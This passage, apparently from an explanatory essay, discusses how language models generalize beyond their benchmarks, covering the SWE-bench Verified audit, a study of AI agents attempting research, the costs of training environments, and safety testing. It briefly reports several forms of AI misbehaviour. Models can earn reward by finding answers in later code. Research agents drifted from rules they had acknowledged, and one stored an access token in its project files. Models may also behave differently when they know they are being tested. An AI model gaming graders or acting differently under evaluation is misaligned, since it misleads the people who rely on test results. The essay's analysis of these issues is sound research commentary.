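A more recent comparison comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. In October 2026, it moved to a version with many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight, while expensive American models did well. The Chinese models may have fallen because their training was aimed at the old public tasks, or because they are worse at ambiguous ones. To tell which, researchers could compare each model's scores on the old public tasks with its scores on new secret tasks of the same kind.

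## Relying on a model outside the range it was tested on

A benchmark score measures how well a model did on one set of problems, but people use the model on other problems. A company wants to know whether the model will fix bugs in its own code, and a safety team wants to know whether the model will behave in use as it did in tests. Neither can tell from a score alone, because performance carries over unevenly from one set of problems to another.

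### An audit of a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each comes from a report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The model receives the report and the code from before programmers solved the problem, and has to solve it by changing the code. Hidden tests then check that the change works and breaks nothing else.

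In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the hidden tests reject correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

The evidence on faulty tests comes from an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that are missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests cover more than the description asks for. One problem describes a single bug, but its tests check fixes for three.

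To find out what models had already seen, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the report. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases to see whether it had.

These faults distort scores in opposite directions. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its chain of thought mentioned a parameter that the tests needed but the report did not explicitly require. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the six-month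 rise. This does not prove that the rise came from memory, since a model can sometimes guess a missing detail, and OpenAI did not estimate how much earlier exposure added to any score. But a gap of a few points between two models on this benchmark is poor evidence that one is better at programming.

Even sound tests on unseen problems would not show how well a model performs on a new codebase. The 12 projects are all public and written in Python, and programmers discuss them widely online. A company's private code may use another language and follow conventions that no public text explains. The company also has to maintain the code, and hidden tests don't measure whether a fix is tidy or clumsy. Programmers at the company could get better evidence by giving the model bugs they have already fixed in private, with the fixes removed, and reading its changes as well as testing them.

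### Research without an automatic check

Research can't be checked with a pass-or-fail test the way a bug fix can, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used human experts in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two papers and had researchers who wrote those papers review the results as they would a conference submission. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up.

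One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other, itself a distribution shift problem, was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate because its data has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and rented processors for experiments.

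The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections.

Both papers relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent on the personality project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried several warning signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no useful signal existed there. Its reviewer called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy.

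The researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Most of the same failures appeared, although this agent did find a dataset with a real-world shift. The evidence is still limited, since it covers only two questions. The reviewers had also already answered those questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Bias probably doesn't fully explain the rejections, because AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

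### Weak transfer, poor judgement or missing feedback

While they worked, the agents could each get feedback from a separate copy of the model that acted as a referee, and from outside AI reviewing tools. In 15 rounds of revision, the referee never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a new approach.

The feedback listed fatal objections beside trivial ones, and it usually returned a "weak reject" for work that the human experts rejected outright. Both agents also gave too much weight to one lenient outside tool's recommendation to accept early drafts. Useful feedback may have been missing in training as well. Developers can reward engineering millions of times because a program can check whether code runs, but no program reliably checks whether an experiment answers a question.

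The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after weak tests and left more than half of their model budget unspent. "Poor judgement" is a fair description of this failure but doesn't explain why it happened, and the study's coauthors disagree about whether the problem was judgement, creativity or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion.

Weak transfer would explain why the agents could do the engineering, which probably resembles much of their training, but not the research. However, the study did not measure what the models had trained on or vary how familiar the questions were. The agents did not obviously lack knowledge of the subject either, since the reviewers found the agents' first ideas similar to their own. Some failures were unrelated to the subject. The agents exceeded the page limit and, as the days passed, stopped following rules they had acknowledged at the start,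 which looks more like a problem with long tasks.

A direct test of transfer would give the same agents questions of similar difficulty, some close to published work and some far from it. If they did just as badly on the familiar questions, poor transfer would not be the main cause of their failures. For now, the study supports the narrower conclusion that being good at the engineering side of research did not make the agents good at the rest of it.

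### Sutskever's two students

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models that do well on hard tests still make strange mistakes. For example, a model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

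Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects developers take ideas for training tasks from public benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

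Like Chollet's argument about measuring intelligence, the comparison implies that a model's coding score is weaker evidence of how it will perform on a new codebase if it trained on huge numbers of problems like those on the test. This holds even if the practice does no harm.

Sutskever's other argument is that people must have a better way of learning. Evolution may have prepared us to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people learn them reliably anyway. A teenager also learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. Sutskever believes machines could learn in a similar way, but declined to explain how.

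Neither argument is an experiment, and "generalise worse" combines two claims. The first is that models need more examples to learn a skill, and the second is that less of what they learn carries over to other tasks. The driver example mainly illustrates the first. Controlled results on the second are more mixed than Sutskever suggests, since puzzle training clearly improved one model's mathematics, while mathematics training did little for another model's logic.

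Patel asked whether pre-training might not generalise much either, and might only seem to because its data covers so much. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pre-training data. A model may make a mistake because the data happened to give less support for that case.

### Training on a wide enough range of tasks

If transfer is weak, developers could try to train on so many tasks that most useful work becomes in-distribution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known defender of very broad training, but he expects it to improve transfer, not make transfer unnecessary. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said the aim is not to teach a model every possible skill.

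Amodei's evidence is the history of pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out the relationship between them. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as it expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He is less certain about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he says training on checkable tasks already helps with such work.

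Patel objected that companies would hardly need to build separate training for Slack or a web browser if models could learn such things on the job. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, takes the stricter view that training may have to cover tasks directly instead of relying on models to transfer what they learned elsewhere. It describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as still fairly limited, and says that automating AI research may require training tasks that "tile the space" of that work.

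An experiment could test these views by leaving one kind of task out of training and adding more and more of the others. Performance on the missing task should keep rising if Amodei is right, but level off early if coverage explains most of the improvement. Companies that train large models could run this experiment, but they rarely publish enough about their data for anyone else to interpret the result.

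### What training environments cost and leave out

Developers widen the range of tasks covered by reinforcement learning by building environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each comes with tasks and a grader, usually a program or another model that scores the result. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, asked 18 people in the industry what these environments cost.

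| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computation to train on one task | $2,400 |

The website price comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such copies. The last figure is an estimate from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. It assumes that every task is used five times and that each use takes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens, which cost $480 at $15 per million tokens. Mechanize builds environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers that cheap tasks cost more in the end.

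At these prices, a copy of one complex software product with 500 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $800,000, plus $1.2 million for computation. Anthropic has reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for at least 1,250 of these, excluding computation. So a large developer can afford to cover the software that most offices use, but it has little reason to build an environment for one firm's internal procedures.

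Spending more money does not solve every problem. As in the experiments with arithmetic stories, a model must sometimes succeed at a task to learn from it, and several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. Graders also miss things that matter. Many solutions to a programming task pass the tests, but some are better designed than others, and a model may earn the reward by finding the answer in a later version of the code. One interviewee said that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but transfer less well than other tasks.

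The tasks people want models to do also change over time. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 argues that whenever a model masters one kind of problem, people start using it for new ones, which expose new gaps. Forethought argues that models understand today's research methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use them, and that a newly invented method would have almost none.

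Forethought nevertheless expects the need for coverage to disappear eventually. The AlphaZero learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is poor at Go. If AI systems invented a way of learning from as few examples as people need, they could pick up each new job quickly. That is possible, but AI systems would first have to become good at research, and Forethought accepts that a shortage of suitable data could delay this. The two rejected papers are a reason to take the possible delay seriously.

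### Consequences for forecasts

How soon AI could do most human work depends partly on whether language models' abilities transfer. The 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* defines general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. It argues that if language models cannot reason this way, and neither larger models nor added tools can make up for it, dangerous AI is at least one major breakthrough away. If they can, more computation might soon produce an AI researcher, and progress could become very fast.

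The essay also considers whether models only need to become more reliable at each step, in which case further growth should solve the problem.

The author initially gave a 65% chance that the existing approach, with tools, would eventually do original AI research. In a review 18 months later, the author still considered the question important for timelines but thought the evidence for general reasoning had become significantly stronger. The author also noted that Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85% on the original ARC-AGI test, the score required for the contest's grand prize.

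Models quickly overcame the essay's examples of failure, which is a good reason not to base a long timeline on any one failure. It is weaker evidence that the next failure will disappear without special effort. In the "deep" world that Epoch AI describes, one advance should bring many new abilities at once, while in the "contingent" world, abilities should arrive one by one, starting with those that are easy to teach and check. Forecasters should therefore name the abilities their forecasts depend on and explain how they expect models to acquire them.

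Experts can misjudge which abilities will come first. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 collaborators, who gave a median chance of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They were right to doubt the research, but they were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical obstacles expected errors that the agent could not resolve, but the agents resolved all but one. Failure at open-ended research also doesn't rule out fast progress in AI because, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how much of that progress depends on such research rather than on improving measurable results.

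### Consequences for safety testing

Safety tests check either whether a model behaves acceptably or whether it can do something dangerous. Coding scores are also relevant to the second kind of test, because OpenAI tracks autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Uneven transfer beyond the tested range can lead testers to overestimate or underestimate a model's risk.

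Suppose a model behaves acceptably in all of 300 independent trials. If real use matches the trials, testers can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 1% of the time, which could still mean up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. If real use differs, for example because conversations are longer or the model has new tools, this limit no longer applies. Some problems appear only in long runs. In one of the six-day research projects, the agent saved an access token, a kind of password, in its project files.

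One difference between testing and use can be that the model knows it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated, and note that this could have affected the agents' behaviour. They add that hiding an evaluation from capable models is becoming harder. Good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weaker evidence of how it will behave when it does not think it is being tested.

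Conversely, a model that fails to do something dangerous in a test may still have the ability. A test can hide a skill, as it did with the correct bug fixes that failed because of a function's name. The agent software can too. In a pilot run, GPT-5.3 Codex, a model designed for coding, could not use the software that Kirgis and colleagues had chosen. A tester who stopped there would have learned more about the software than about the model. The unreadable prompts in some of the obfuscated block-stacking problems had a similar effect.

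Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, testers can change the wording, let the model write out its steps and run code, and fine-tune it on a few examples. Fine-tuning matters because a few examples were enough to repair the missing combination in the letter-string models. If the model still fails, it is much more likely to lack the ability, though this is never certain.

Successes also need checking, because the model may have recalled the answer instead of working it out. How much this matters depends on the risk. Fixing a bug from memory makes a model look like a better programmer than it is, but recalled instructions for a weapon are dangerous even if the model couldn't have worked them out itself.

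### What a score supports under each kind of shift

The table applies this to the five kinds of shift, for a model that scores highly on a familiar version of a task.

| What is new | What the high score supports | What else could explain a failure on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Success within the tested range, but not when something that never varied in the tests starts to vary | The new values make the calculation longer or harder |
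| Number of steps | Success up to the tested length | Small slips add up, or the answer does not fit in the space allowed |
| Wording or format | Success in the wordings and software used for the test | The model misreads the question, or the grader rejects a correct answer |
| Combination of known steps | Success at each step separately, with weak support for the whole task | The model has the skills but needs a few examples of combining them |
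| Rule | Success under the usual rule only | A habit from the usual rule interferes, and a reminder or a program might overcome it |
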